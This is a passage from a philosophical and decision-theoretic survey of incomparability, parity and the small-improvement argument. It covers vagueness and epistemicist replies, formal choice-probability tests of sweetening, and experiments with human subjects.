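A man with thinning hair may be a borderline case of "bald", so that it is neither true nor false that he is bald. On the vagueness view, Mozart and Michelangelo are a borderline case of "more creative than".

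Supervaluationism is the usual way of making this precise. A vague expression has many admissible precisifications, which are ways of giving it an exact meaning. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and indeterminate otherwise. One could make "better career" exact by fixing how much pay counts against interesting work. Law is better than philosophy on some of these precisifications and worse on others. An extra $1,000 for the lawyer makes law better on a few more of them, but not on all, so it remains indeterminate which career is better.

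On each exact meaning, however, one career is better or the two are equally good. So it is true that one of the three relations holds, but not true of any particular one that it holds. Completeness and PI-transitivity both still hold. The small-improvement argument goes wrong in its negative premises. "A+ is not better than B" is indeterminate, and a person who asserts it has confused "it is not true that A+ is better" with "it is false that A+ is better".

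Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, concluded that the argument cannot establish incomparability in a strict sense, because it does not distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. Gustafsson thinks this objection fails because it relies on the mere possibility of indeterminacy. That possibility may indeed be too little. If the premises state that certain comparisons are false, the argument does not apply to a pair for which those comparisons are indeterminate, so such a pair is not a counterexample. Yet Gustafsson also rejects the small-improvement argument, because he thinks some of its comparisons might be indeterminate. He and Espinoza therefore agree that indeterminacy defeats the argument but disagree about how. People's intuitions about the careers seem to fit "not definitely better" at least as well as "definitely not better".

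John Broome has a more ambitious argument, which would leave no room for either parity or strict incomparability. It depends on his collapsing principle, which applies to any comparative "more F than" and any items x and y:

- If "y is more F than x" is false, and "x is more F than y" is not false, then "x is more F than y" is true.

The collapsing principle rests on the thought that x has an advantage over y in such a case, and that any advantage is enough to make x more F. According to *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases*, Broome also has a general version in terms of degrees of truth.

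Suppose the chain of sculptors continues upwards until they are clearly more creative than Mozart. Suppose also that it has a middle zone, containing Michelangelo, in which it is false that the sculptor is more creative and false that Mozart is. Raz and Chang both need such a zone. If its upper edge is vague, then for some sculptor near the edge, it is false that Mozart is more creative but indeterminate whether the sculptor is. The collapsing principle then implies that the sculptor is more creative, which contradicts the indeterminacy. The edge must therefore be sharp. But it is hard to believe that one small improvement marks an exact edge, so Broome concludes that there is no such zone and that the middle of the chain contains only indeterminate cases.

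Gustafsson's counterexample involves two cavaliers, A and B, who are alike in every way that matters to being a good cavalier, except that A is definitely not bald and B is a borderline case. Baldness makes a cavalier worse. It is false that B is the better cavalier, because at best he too counts as not bald. It is not false that A is better, because B may count as bald. The collapsing principle therefore implies that A is definitely better. But that seems wrong, since only B's baldness could make A better, and it is indeterminate whether B is bald.

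A defender of the principle might reply that A has more hair, so he is less bald and therefore better. But baldness depends on how hair covers the scalp as well as on how much there is, and it may be indeterminate how to weigh the two. One could also stipulate that being bald counts against a cavalier but being *balder* does not. In *A more plausible collapsing principle*, Herlitz and Andersson (2018) try to avoid such counterexamples by weakening the principle. *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle* (2015) defends the original version but concludes that the debate will reach a stalemate unless someone finds a better argument for the principle. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009) presents a model in which vagueness and incomparability coexist.

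The vagueness view does not need Broome's principle. Elson (2017), in *Incommensurability as vagueness*, argues without it that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of these cases. Chang challenges the view more directly by asking how one would settle a borderline case if one had to.

Chang imagines Jack, who knows all the relevant facts and must sort items into two piles. When he reaches Herbert, a borderline case of baldness, he may as well flip a coin. If Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, they have no real disagreement. But if Jack puts Mozart in the "more creative than Michelangelo" pile and Jill does not, they do disagree, and flipping a coin would be inappropriate. The contrast is sharper when the question is whether keeping a certain promise is morally better than bringing about great happiness. Chang infers that these hard comparisons are not borderline cases. She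 allows that other questions about the same comparisons may be vague, such as whether fame during an artist's lifetime counts towards creativity.

Chang's test may reflect something about evaluative words in general. Flipping a coin to decide whether a borderline remark was cruel seems almost as inappropriate, even though "cruel" is surely vague. Chang anticipates a reply like this and says that its defenders must give an account of a kind of vagueness that people are not permitted to resolve arbitrarily. That demand is fair, but it does not refute the reply.

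### Ignorance

Epistemicists offer an alternative to supervaluationism. They think "bald" has a sharp boundary, so one hair can make the difference between being bald and not being bald, but nobody can know where the boundary is. A common explanation for why nobody can know is that the boundary depends on how people use the word, in such a complicated way that slightly different usage would have shifted it without anybody noticing.

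Flanigan and Halstead argue that if epistemicism is true, the options in small-improvement cases are comparable. Either one career is better or the two are equally good, but people cannot tell which, and those who believe in incomparability have mistaken their ignorance of a ranking for the absence of one. The argument's negative premises may then be false even though they seem true to careful judges. Flanigan and Halstead also argue that if epistemicism is true, no options are on a par, whether or not the small-improvement argument relies on vagueness.

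They claim that their account has the further advantage of explaining higher-order hard cases. If the lawyer's salary rises steadily, the comparison with philosophy eventually becomes easy, but it is hard to say at what salary that happens. For an epistemicist, this is more ignorance about another boundary and needs no new explanation.

This differs from Regan's doubt about whether people are good enough at comparing careers. Regan's sceptic might hope to do better with more experience, whereas an epistemicist expects the ignorance to remain even when all the ordinary facts are known. That helps the epistemicist answer Chang's coffee and tea example, which she uses to show that some of these judgements are beyond doubt. A drinker may know exactly how each cup tastes and still not know where the boundary of "tastes better to me" falls. Chang accepts that people can be wrong about taste when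 the difference is imperceptible, as when someone adds a single grain of sugar. She thinks coffee and tea are different because anyone can taste the difference between them, but a person can tell two drinks apart without being able to rank them.

The drawback of this view is that it requires epistemicism, and many people find it incredible that ordinary words have exact boundaries which nobody can discover. It is also puzzling what could make a philosopher's life better than a lawyer's by the equivalent of $312. However, Flanigan and Halstead claim only that their conclusion about hard comparisons follows if epistemicism is true, and they can appeal to serious defences of the theory.

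Ignorance explains insensitivity to small improvements more easily in a person's judgements than in her preferences, unless her uncertainty is too imprecise for her to calculate expected value. Suppose she thinks law is equally likely to be better or worse than philosophy by the equivalent of $5,000. Her expected gain from choosing law is zero. If the lawyer is paid $1,000 more, it rises to $1,000. She still cannot say that law is the better career, but if she goes by expected value, she should prefer it.

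### Comparability as a rule of language

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *The Case for Comparability*, argue from the logic of ordinary language that there are no incomparable options of the kind discussed here. They hold that every comparative expression obeys a principle they call Comparability: if two items are each at least as F as themselves, then at least one of them is at least as F as the other. The requirement that each item be at least as F as itself excludes noncomparable items, such as a fried egg and the number nine when compared for beauty of sound.

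They argue that some inferences that seem plainly valid are valid only if Comparability is true. For example, "Bea is more talented than Aye" seems to follow from "Aye is not as talented as Bea". If the two could be incomparable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. They also argue that failures of Comparability would have absurd consequences and that the well-known arguments against it are weaker than they first appear.

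A defender of incomparability can answer that in everyday English "not as talented as" usually means "less talented than", so the inference is safe for a reason unrelated to logic. But the defender must repeat that answer for every such pattern, and "better than" would become a special case among comparatives. If Dorr and colleagues are right, both parity and strict incomparability are impossible, and we have to explain the small-improvement cases by vagueness or ignorance.

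### Several permissible rankings

In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (2021), Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz offer a model that is useful whichever explanation one favours. They represent the value of a set of options by all the permissible preference rankings of those options. One option is better than another if it ranks higher in every permissible ranking, and two options are equally good if they tie in every one. If law ranks above philosophy in some permissible rankings and below it in others, the two are incomparable in the broad sense.

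In the earlier toy model of careers, law scores 7 for pay and 4 for interest, and philosophy scores 4 and 7. Suppose a person may give pay any weight *w* from 0.4 to 0.6, and interest gets the remaining 1 − *w*. Law's value is then 7*w* + 4(1 − *w*), and philosophy's is 4*w* + 7(1 − *w*). Law ranks higher in the half of the permissible range where *w* is above 0.5.

A raise of *r* points puts law ahead when (3 + *r*)*w* > 3(1 − *w*), which simplifies to *w* > 3 / (6 + *r*). A larger raise therefore puts law ahead at lower values of *w*.

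| Raise in pay score | Law ranks above philosophy when *w* exceeds | Share of permissible weights that favour law | Is law better? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 50% | No |
| 0.1 | 0.492 | 54% | No |
| 1 | 0.429 | 86% | No |
| 2 | 0.375 | 100% | Yes |

Law with any of these raises is better than law without one, since more pay helps at every permissible weight. Yet a raise of 0.1 does not make law better than philosophy, because a person may still weight interest heavily enough to rank philosophy first. Once the raise exceeds 1.5 points, no permissible weight favours philosophy. The model therefore predicts that the comparison is insensitive to small improvements but sensitive to large ones, without violating PI-transitivity.

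The prediction about large improvements depends on which weights are permissible. If it were permissible to give pay no weight, no raise would make law better than philosophy. Depending on which rankings it counts as permissible, the model can cover both ordinary cases and those that *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* examines, in which even a huge improvement to one option doesn't make it better than the other.

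Hájek and Rabinowicz also use the share of rankings to define degrees of commensurability. With a raise of 1 point, law is close to being better, and they call an option "almost better" when its share is just short of 100%. These degrees are a problem for Chang's suggestion that comparability is all or nothing. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, regard the model as an advance but criticise how Hájek and Rabinowicz apply it in population ethics.

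The permissible-rankings model has the same mathematics as the supervaluationist view, with permissible rankings in place of precisifications. The two differ over what is true when the rankings disagree, though no choice between a career in law and one in philosophy would reveal the difference. On the supervaluationist view, it is true that either one career is better or they are equally good, because this holds on every precisification. On the permissible-rankings model, the same claim is false, because neither career ranks higher in every ranking and they do not tie in every ranking.

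### What each view predicts for A+ against B

Large improvements do not separate strict incomparability, as Raz understands it, from Chang's parity. Raz allows that a highly successful life of one kind may be better than a modestly successful life of another, even when modestly successful lives of the two kinds are incomparable. The table assumes an agent who accepts that A+ is better than A and whose preferences follow her judgements of value. It includes exact equality for contrast, because the sweetening test is well suited to exclude only that hypothesis. The other hypotheses make largely the same predictions, so the test alone cannot distinguish them.

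| View of A and B | What holds between A+ and B after a small improvement | Predicted response to the small improvement | Predicted response to a very large improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly equal | A+ is better | Prefers A+ | Prefers A+ |
| Strictly incomparable | No comparative relation | No preference | Usually prefers A+, but may still have no preference |
| On a par | Parity | No preference | Prefers A+ |
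| Vague | Indeterminate which of the three relations holds | No definite preference | Prefers A+ once it is better on every precisification |
| Unknown | One of the three relations, but nobody can tell which | No judgement that A+ is better, though she may prefer it on expected value | Prefers A+ once the improvement exceeds any lead that B could have |
| Several permissible rankings | A+ ranks above B in some permissible rankings but not in all | May prefer either or neither | Prefers A+ once it ranks higher in every permissible ranking |

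## How sweetening is read from choices

A tester can observe only which option a person picks, not whether the person lacks a preference, so she has to restate the small-improvement argument's claims about preference as claims about choices.

### Sweetening both options

Caspar Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes an attitude that is "insensitive to mild sweetening". A person has this attitude when, all things considered, she has no preference between A and B, and she prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, yet she has no preference between A+ and B or between B+ and A. Hare adds that the attitude may be a turbulent "tortured ambivalence", so someone without a preference may still care a great deal about the choice.

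The career case improves only one option, so it can miss a small hidden preference. If someone prefers philosophy by the equivalent of $3,000 a year without noticing, raising the philosopher's salary by $1,000 widens the gap to $4,000, which she is more likely to notice. Sweetening each option in turn is more likely to reveal such a preference.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that there is little reason to expect advanced artificial agents to have complete preferences. He uses sweetening to distinguish indifference from a missing ranking. His first example is two pots that each contain ten one-dollar bills. A person with no preference between them is indifferent, because she will prefer the first pot if someone adds a dollar to it and the second if someone takes a dollar from the first. She might also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and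 her long-lost wedding album, and still not prefer the egg when it comes with a dollar. In that case she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which is incomparability in the broad sense. A tester can also "sour" the egg by making it slightly worse, and she may still not prefer the album.

One reader objected that the egg and the album are merely hard to value. If the person can't predict what either is worth to her to within a dollar, the extra dollar falls within her margin of error. With perfect information, the reader argued, any tie would be exact and a dollar would break it. Thornley answered that this is a strong claim, since someone who knows ice cream flavours well might prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, but have no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint.

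The ice cream example answers the objection about as well as Chang's coffee and tea did, since the eater is an authority on her own taste. The objection is also weak in the egg case because, as with the two careers, someone whose uncertainty is evenly balanced should prefer the sweetened option if she goes by expected value. She would ignore the dollar only if it were too small to register in such a large estimate, which is a separate explanation with its own test.

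### Why a single choice proves nothing

A person who has no ranking of the egg and the album may pick arbitrarily when they have to choose. Thornley therefore calls it a bad argument to infer that someone who sometimes takes the egg and sometimes the album must be indifferent. A single choice of the album over the egg with a dollar could reflect a coin flip, a slip, or a preference for the album.

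Repeating the question helps, but when the answers vary, we need to say what counts as a preference. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, propose that a person prefers one option to another only if her attraction to it stays the same over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes of context. They quote Amos Tversky's 1969 observation that people who face the same pair of options repeatedly often don't choose the same one each time. On their definition, such variation counts against completeness, but they admit that a defender of completeness could treat it as random error around a complete ranking.

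Cailloux and Destercke put more weight on systematic changes. In one experiment they describe, subjects considered two programs for a polluted beach, a complete clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose directly between the programs, 48 percent took the complete clean-up. The experimenters asked another 170 people to fill in a missing value so that the two programs would be equally good, and only 12 percent gave answers that favoured the complete clean-up. A sweetening test should therefore ask about every pair in the same way. Otherwise a change of procedure could look like a failure to respond to the sweetener.

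A tester therefore needs three choice probabilities, all from the same kind of question:

- p(A over B), for the base pair
- p(A+ over A), for the dominance check, which shows whether the agent treats the sweetener as an improvement
- p(A+ over B), for the comparison that decides the test

Using p(A over B) to find a base pair assumes that a person with no preference will choose each option about half the time. Incomparability doesn't require this, because it permits either choice without specifying how often a person should make it. Someone with no ranking might always take the option on the left or the more familiar one. A choice probability near 0.50 is a sensible place to look for a missing preference, but a person could lack one and still choose A nine times out of ten.

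Earlier answers can also affect later choices. Thornley defends a policy of never choosing an option that you strictly disprefer to one you have already turned down, which protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. Suppose a person following this policy turns down A+ for B, and the tester then offers her A or B. She prefers A+ to A, so she must take B, although she has no preference between A and B. If she treats the test as one long series of trades, p(A over B) will depend on the order of the questions, so the tester needs to make clear that each choice is separate from the others.

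### The log-odds benchmark

To know whether p(A+ over B) is surprisingly low, the tester needs a prediction for an agent with ordinary, complete preferences and some random error. The usual model gives each option a fixed utility. On every trial the agent perceives each utility with a little independent noise and picks whichever option seems better. For one standard form of noise, the choice probabilities follow the logistic (or logit) rule:

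p(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(u(Y) − u(X)))

Here u(X) is the utility of X, in units that reflect the amount of noise. Rearranging gives the odds of choosing X, p / (1 − p), as e^(u(X) − u(Y)). The natural logarithm of the odds is then just the difference in utility:

log-odds(X over Y) = u(X) − u(Y)

The difference between A+ and B is the difference between A+ and A plus the difference between A and B. So the log-odds add up:

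log-odds(A+ over B) = log-odds(A+ over A) + log-odds(A over B)

Suppose p(A over B) is 0.50 and p(A+ over A) is 0.95. The log-odds are ln(0.50/0.50) = 0 for the base pair and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the dominance check. Their sum is 2.94, so p(A+ over B) should also be 0.95.

Suppose the tester finds that it is 0.55. The log-odds are then only 0.20. The sweetener is worth almost fifteen times as much when measured against A as against B, and no fixed set of utilities with this kind of noise allows that.

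The rule also covers base pairs that aren't exactly balanced, which in practice is nearly all of them. If p(A over B) is 0.40, the odds for A are 2 to 3. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, and 19 × 2/3 is about 12.7, so p(A+ over B) should be about 0.93. A slight lead for B therefore can't explain a result of 0.55.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

For an exactly balanced base pair, the noise doesn't have to be logistic. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, describes a broader class of models called Simple Scalability, in which each option has a fixed utility and the choice probability depends only on the two utilities, rising with the first and falling with the second. The class includes the logit model and the probit model, which uses normally distributed noise. If p(A over B) is exactly 0.50, A and B must have the same utility. Replacing A with B in any other comparison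 then leaves the choice probability unchanged, so p(A+ over B) must equal p(A+ over A). This is a probabilistic version of the substitution principle that Chang used in her 2017 paper.

Simple Scalability is equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity, provided the researcher has choice probabilities for every pair. This condition requires that if p(X over Y) and p(Y over Z) are both at least 0.50, then p(X over Z) is at least as large as the larger of the two. If p(A+ over A) is 0.95 and p(A over B) is 0.50, then p(A+ over B) must be at least 0.95. A result of 0.55 violates the condition by a wide margin.

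Strong stochastic transitivity guarantees that A+ beats B at least as often as it beats A only if A beats B at least half the time. If A beats B with probability 0.45, A+ can beat A with probability 0.95 and B with probability only 0.55 without violating the condition, although the log-odds rule predicts about 0.94 for A+ over B. Hare's second sweetener, which improves B to B+, solves this problem. B beats A with probability 0.55, so if B+ beats B with probability 0.95, it must beat A with probability at least 0.95. By sweetening both options, the tester can always start from the one that is slightly ahead.

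Psychologists have known for decades that models of this kind can wrongly predict how small bonuses affect choices. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes reported an example from Leonard Savage in 1965, and *Elimination by aspects* (Tversky, 1972) gives a version about holidays. A person can't decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome, and is equally likely to choose either. She would certainly choose Paris with a $1 bonus over Paris without it. According to Simple Scalability, she should then certainly choose Paris with the bonus over Rome, which is absurd.

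Tversky's own theory explains the example by what the options have in common. A chooser picks a feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, and eliminates any option that lacks it. Features that both options share don't affect the choice. The two trips to Paris differ only by the dollar, so the chooser always takes the trip that includes it. When the alternative is Rome, the chooser could also pick any feature that only one of the cities has. If the distinctive features of each city have a total weight of 10 and the dollar has a weight of 0.1, the probability of choosing Paris with the bonus over Rome is 10.1 / 20.1, or just over 0.50.

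### When one comparison is harder than another

Savage's example shows that independent noise is a poor assumption when one option is an improved copy of the other, but not that the traveller lacks a ranking. She may have fixed utilities for all the options but find some pairs much harder to compare.

Si reviews two classes of models that allow for this. Both divide the difference in utility by a number that represents how hard the two options are to compare, so a harder comparison brings the choice probability closer to one half. In the more restrictive class, Moderate Utility, these numbers behave like distances, so if X is easy to compare with Y, and Y with Z, then X can't be arbitrarily hard to compare with Z. In Si's example of a new professor buying a laptop, two machines that differ only in colour are easy to compare, whereas two with different operating systems, speeds and storage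 capacities are not.

Suppose A and B both have a utility of 0 and A+ has a utility of 1. If the difficulty is 0.34 for A+ against A and 5 for A+ against B, the logistic rule gives the agent a 0.95 probability of choosing A+ over A and a 0.55 probability of choosing it over B. If the difficulty of A against B is also 5, the three difficulties behave like distances. The agent's preferences are complete. She is exactly indifferent between A and B and prefers A+ to both, but she often makes mistakes when comparing A+ with B.

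This is a serious problem for the test, because an agent for whom A and B are exactly equal can produce the pattern that seemed to refute equality. The original philosophical argument avoids the problem by taking as a premise that the person does not prefer A+ to B. A tester has to infer this from a choice probability, and a probability of 0.55 may poorly reflect a real preference.

In theory, the exact value of p(A+ over B) could help. In both classes of models, an agent who values A+ even slightly more than B must choose A+ more than half the time. If the three probabilities were exactly 0.50, 0.95 and 0.50, no fixed utilities could produce them, however hard the comparisons were. But no finite number of trials can distinguish 0.50 from 0.501.

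### Preferences that vary

Utilities may also change from one moment to the next. For example, an agent who cares about two things might weight them differently each time she chooses, drawing a weight *w* at random with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She then values A at 10*w*, B at 10(1 − *w*) and A+ at 11*w*.

- She chooses A over B when 10*w* > 10(1 − *w*), which means *w* > 1/2. The probability is 0.50.
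- She chooses A+ over A when 11*w* > 10*w*, which is true for every weight above 0. The probability is 1.
- She chooses A+ over B when 11*w* > 10(1 − *w*), which means *w* > 10/21. The probability is 11/21, or about 0.52.

She therefore seems almost completely insensitive to the sweetener, even though on each draw she has an exact value for every option and her preferences are complete and transitive. The sweetener changes her choice between A and B only if *w* falls between 10/21 and 1/2, which happens in about 2 percent of draws. A larger sweetener doesn't produce a sharp change either. If A+ were worth twice as much as A at every weight, she would choose it over B only two-thirds of the time.

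Researchers call this kind of explanation a mixture model. Someone's choices come from a probability distribution over transitive rankings, and she may have a different ranking each time. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* tests the model on people who made each choice up to 15 times, and *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* applies it to language models. For up to five options, a set of forced-choice probabilities fits the model if and only if every three options satisfy this inequality:

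p(X over Y) + p(Y over Z) − p(X over Z) ≤ 1

If X, Y and Z are A+, A and B, with p(A+ over A) = 0.95 and p(A over B) = 0.50, then p(A+ over B) must be at least 0.45. A beats B in 50 percent of draws, and A+ fails to beat A in only 5 percent, so in at least 45 percent of draws A+ beats A and A beats B. In those draws, a transitive ranking must put A+ above B.

The bound makes it hard to rule out varying preferences by sweetening alone. When p(A over B) is 0.50, the lower limit on p(A+ over B) is at most 0.50, however reliably the agent chooses A+ over A. An agent that is insensitive to sweetening chooses A+ over B about half the time, which always fits some mixture of complete rankings. The inequality is more restrictive when the base pair is not close. Si gives the probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, which no mixture of transitive rankings can produce because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 is 1.2, above the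 limit of 1. But if the agent already chooses A over B nine times out of ten, it has a preference between them, and the test needs a pair without one.

Varying weights are also hard to distinguish from the permissible-rankings model of Hájek and Rabinowicz. An agent who accepts many weights at once and picks one at random for each choice will have the same choice probabilities as an agent whose weights fluctuate.

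An experimenter could ask someone to choose between A and B and, soon after, between A+ and B. If the weight that led her to choose A over B lasts for a minute, she should also choose A+ over B, because every weight that favours A also favours A+. An agent who flips a coin each time would instead choose B over A+ in half of the cases where she had first chosen A. People may also repeat an answer just to seem consistent, so agreement would be weak evidence for a lasting weight, while frequent disagreement would be better evidence against one.

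Pooling the answers of different people creates the same pattern more easily. Suppose half of a group prefers law, the other half prefers philosophy, and a $1,000 raise isn't enough to change anyone's mind. Everyone prefers law with the raise to law without it. The pooled probability of choosing law over philosophy is then 0.50 with or without the raise, and the probability of choosing law with the raise over law without it is 1, even though everyone has a preference between law and philosophy. Si finds a real case of this kind in an experiment on snacks. Subjects chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 percent of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61 percent of the time. These figures violate strong stochastic transitivity, but a population in which some people always want chocolate and others always want fruit would produce them without any individual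 randomness. A sweetening test on people therefore needs repeated choices from each person, or some other way to find out who had no preference to begin with.

### Thick indifference

Small differences in utility may have no effect on choice, contrary to what the rival explanations so far have assumed. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, starts from the point that people can't discriminate perfectly between utilities, and develops a theory in which indifference is not transitive. His example is a row of 401 coffee cups, like the row described earlier, in which each cup contains one-hundredth of a cube more sugar than the one before.

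A semiorder is a ranking with a threshold. The agent prefers one option to another only if its utility is higher by more than some fixed amount, and otherwise she is indifferent between them. This is thick indifference, since options with slightly different utilities can count as tied. A small sweetener may therefore fail to break a tie even though all the options are comparable.

The dominance check tests the simplest version of this explanation. If a hundredth of a cube is too little to taste, the drinker won't prefer the improved cup to the original, and p(A+ over A) will be close to 0.50. From that result, the tester learns only that the sweetener was too small. If p(A+ over A) is 0.95, the sweetener must exceed the threshold, at least when the agent compares A+ with A.

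An agent with a fixed threshold can still pass the dominance check. Suppose the threshold is 5, the sweetener is worth 6, and B is worth 3 more than A. The agent is indifferent between A and B, because a difference of 3 is below the threshold. She prefers A+ to A, because 6 is above it. But A+ is worth only 3 more than B, so she is indifferent between those two. She therefore passes the dominance check and is insensitive to the sweetener, even though she can compare all three options.

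Sweetening B shows that she lacks the attitude Hare describes, because B+ is worth 9 more than A and she therefore prefers it. This test works in general if the two sweeteners are equally valuable. Call the value of each sweetener *s*, the threshold *t*, and B's lead over A *d*, which may be negative. If the agent doesn't prefer A+ to B, then *s* − *d* is at most *t*. If she doesn't prefer B+ to A, then *s* + *d* is at most *t*. Adding the two inequalities gives 2*s* ≤ 2*t*, so the sweetener's value can't exceed the threshold. But then she wouldn't have preferred A+ to A. So no agent with a single fixed threshold can have the attitude Hare describes.

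An agent whose threshold depends on the pair can still have that attitude. The earlier agent, who applied a half-point margin only to careers that were not equally interesting, would pass the dominance check and respond to neither sweetener. A positive control with two similar legal careers would show that $1,000 can decide her choice between similar options, but not whether her threshold is higher for law and philosophy or whether she has no ranking of them.

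Real thresholds also seem blurred. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, note that standard models of noisy utility make indifference thin, because exact ties have zero probability, whereas semiorders make it thick but don't allow for randomness. They had 113 people choose between lines of slightly different length and paid them more for a longer line. People chose a 240-pixel line over a 239-pixel one 49.7 percent of the time. The longer line was chosen 57 percent of the time when the difference was 2 pixels, 74 percent when it was 7 and 96 percent when it was 20. This rise was gradual, whereas a sharp threshold with random choice below it would have produced a sudden jump.

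Duffy and Smith also ran trials in which people could let the computer flip a coin instead of choosing a line. People used this option at least once in 518 sets of five identical choices, but they used it all five times in only 3 of those sets. So a sweetening test with an "indifferent" button would still need repeated trials. The button also wouldn't separate indifference from a missing ranking unless subjects understood the difference.

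### Which patterns exclude which explanations

The table assumes that the tester has enough trials to trust the probabilities, and that they all come from one agent.

| p(A over B) | p(A+ over A) | p(A+ over B) | What the pattern excludes | What could still explain it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | A sweetener that the agent reliably treats as an improvement | Indifference, thick indifference, incomparability or random answers |
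| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Insensitivity to this sweetener | Indifference, with the same noise in every comparison |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.55 | Fixed utilities with the same noise in every comparison | Incomparability, varying weights, a harder comparison between A+ and B, or a wider threshold for unlike options |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.30 | Varying transitive rankings, and coin flips between A+ and B | A bonus that counts against A+ only when B is the alternative |

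A result of 0.30 might occur if, for example, the $1,000 looks like a bribe to give up philosophy, though someone who had already decided on law would see it as a welcome raise. The agent then prefers B to A+, so the result isn't insensitivity to sweetening.

In the 0.55 case, sweetening B as well can rule out a single fixed threshold. The other explanations remain possible, and some imply that the agent has a ranking while others imply that she doesn't. To choose between them, a tester needs evidence besides the three probabilities, such as whether the agent will pay to postpone the choice or whether her answers stay the same when she has more time to think.

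## Small bonuses in experiments with people

Philosophers usually test the small-improvement argument on their own intuitions. Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, asked lay people about two hard choices. Their standard example compares careers in law and art, and the sweetener is two extra holidays for the lawyer. A majority of participants gave the answers the argument depends on, though around 40 percent did not.

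### Asking people about small improvements

Two careers that a philosopher finds hard to compare may be easy for someone else to compare. In a follow-up, Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, therefore asked 151 online participants to name their own base pairs. Each named two drinks, two events or two university courses, neither of which seemed better than the other. Participants then imagined a 5 percent discount on one option and said whether it was now better than the other. Finally, they completed the dominance check, comparing the discounted option with the same option at full price. A control group of 103 people answered only the dominance check.

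| Type of option | Participants who said A+ was neither better nor worse than B | How many of these said A+ was better than A | Control group who said A+ was better than A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drinks | 21 (38%) | 6 | 85% |
| Events | 14 (37%) | 3 | 91% |
| Courses | 29 (51%) | 17 | 89% |

Of the 151 participants, only 26 (17 percent) were insensitive to the sweetener in the full sense, and another 38 (25 percent) ignored the discount in both comparisons. In the control group, only 9 to 15 percent did not call the discounted option better, so the order of the questions seems to have changed some answers. Perhaps people who had just said the discount made no difference wanted to be consistent.

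Reuter and Messerli conclude that most people show the pattern only for important choices, such as a course of study. The evidence for this is weak. The p-value is 0.035 for the difference between courses and drinks, and 0.022 for the difference between courses and events. They say they applied a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold for significance when researchers make several comparisons. For two comparisons the threshold would be 0.025, and only the second result meets it. A 5 percent discount is also worth far more on tuition than on a drink, so the courses and drinks differed in the size of the sweetener as well as in importance.

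They also describe the 26 participants as violating transitivity. But as in Raz's test, the non-transitive relation is "not better than", so someone with no ranking of two courses can give these answers without being irrational.

In other studies in the same paper, Reuter and Messerli asked whether people would let a coin decide. Participants were about as willing to flip one in hard cases as when the options were equally good, although Chang thinks a coin flip is inappropriate in hard cases. So a tester learns little from people's willingness to randomize if randomizing is free.

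Messerli and Reuter's earlier paper also used the size of the sweetener to separate strict incomparability from parity. Suppose Steve chooses law over art once law comes with two extra holidays, but Sandra needs six. Messerli and Reuter argue that if the careers are strictly incomparable, the holidays alone must determine the choice, so people who care more about holidays should need fewer of them. They report that in some hard cases people do not treat the options as incomparable, and they favour parity or rough equality. But the same prediction about holidays seems to follow from parity, because if law has to improve by a certain amount to become better than art, a person who values each holiday more will also need fewer.

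### Bonuses on real gambles

Participants in those surveys only imagined their discounts. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) used real payments and added a bonus to both options, much as Hare's definition requires. According to Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, a subject could commit to a lottery with slightly increased prizes, commit to a sum of money with the same small increase, or give up the increase and choose between the original lottery and sum a week later.

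Someone who is exactly indifferent should commit to either option and take the bonus, while someone with a settled preference should commit to the option she prefers. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore treated a decision to wait as evidence that the subject had no ranking of the options, and they concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". The main weakness is the week's delay. A subject with complete preferences might wait because she expects to learn something or change her mind.

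In *Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making?*, Sautua (2017) gave each participant a gamble and offered a small bonus for switching to another. The two gambles were equally risky in some conditions. In others, Sautua explains in a later paper, they were equally ambiguous, meaning participants did not know the odds.

Suppose a participant starts with a bet that pays €10 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, and can switch to the same bet on black with a €0.50 bonus. She thinks the chance of red could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. At 60 percent, her red bet is worth €6 on average, and black with the bonus is worth €4.50. At 40 percent, red is worth €4 and black with the bonus €6.50. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, summarise a model by Truman Bewley in which a person prefers one bet to another only if it has the higher expected utility at every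 probability she considers possible. On that model, this participant has no preference between the two bets and may keep red. If she knew that the chance of red was exactly 50 percent, she would prefer black with the bonus.

People also turn down bonuses when they know the odds, because they fear they would regret switching if the new gamble lost. Sautua found that this fear and indecisiveness about ambiguous odds were equally important causes of refusals to switch. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of incomparability unless the test includes a comparison group that knows the odds.

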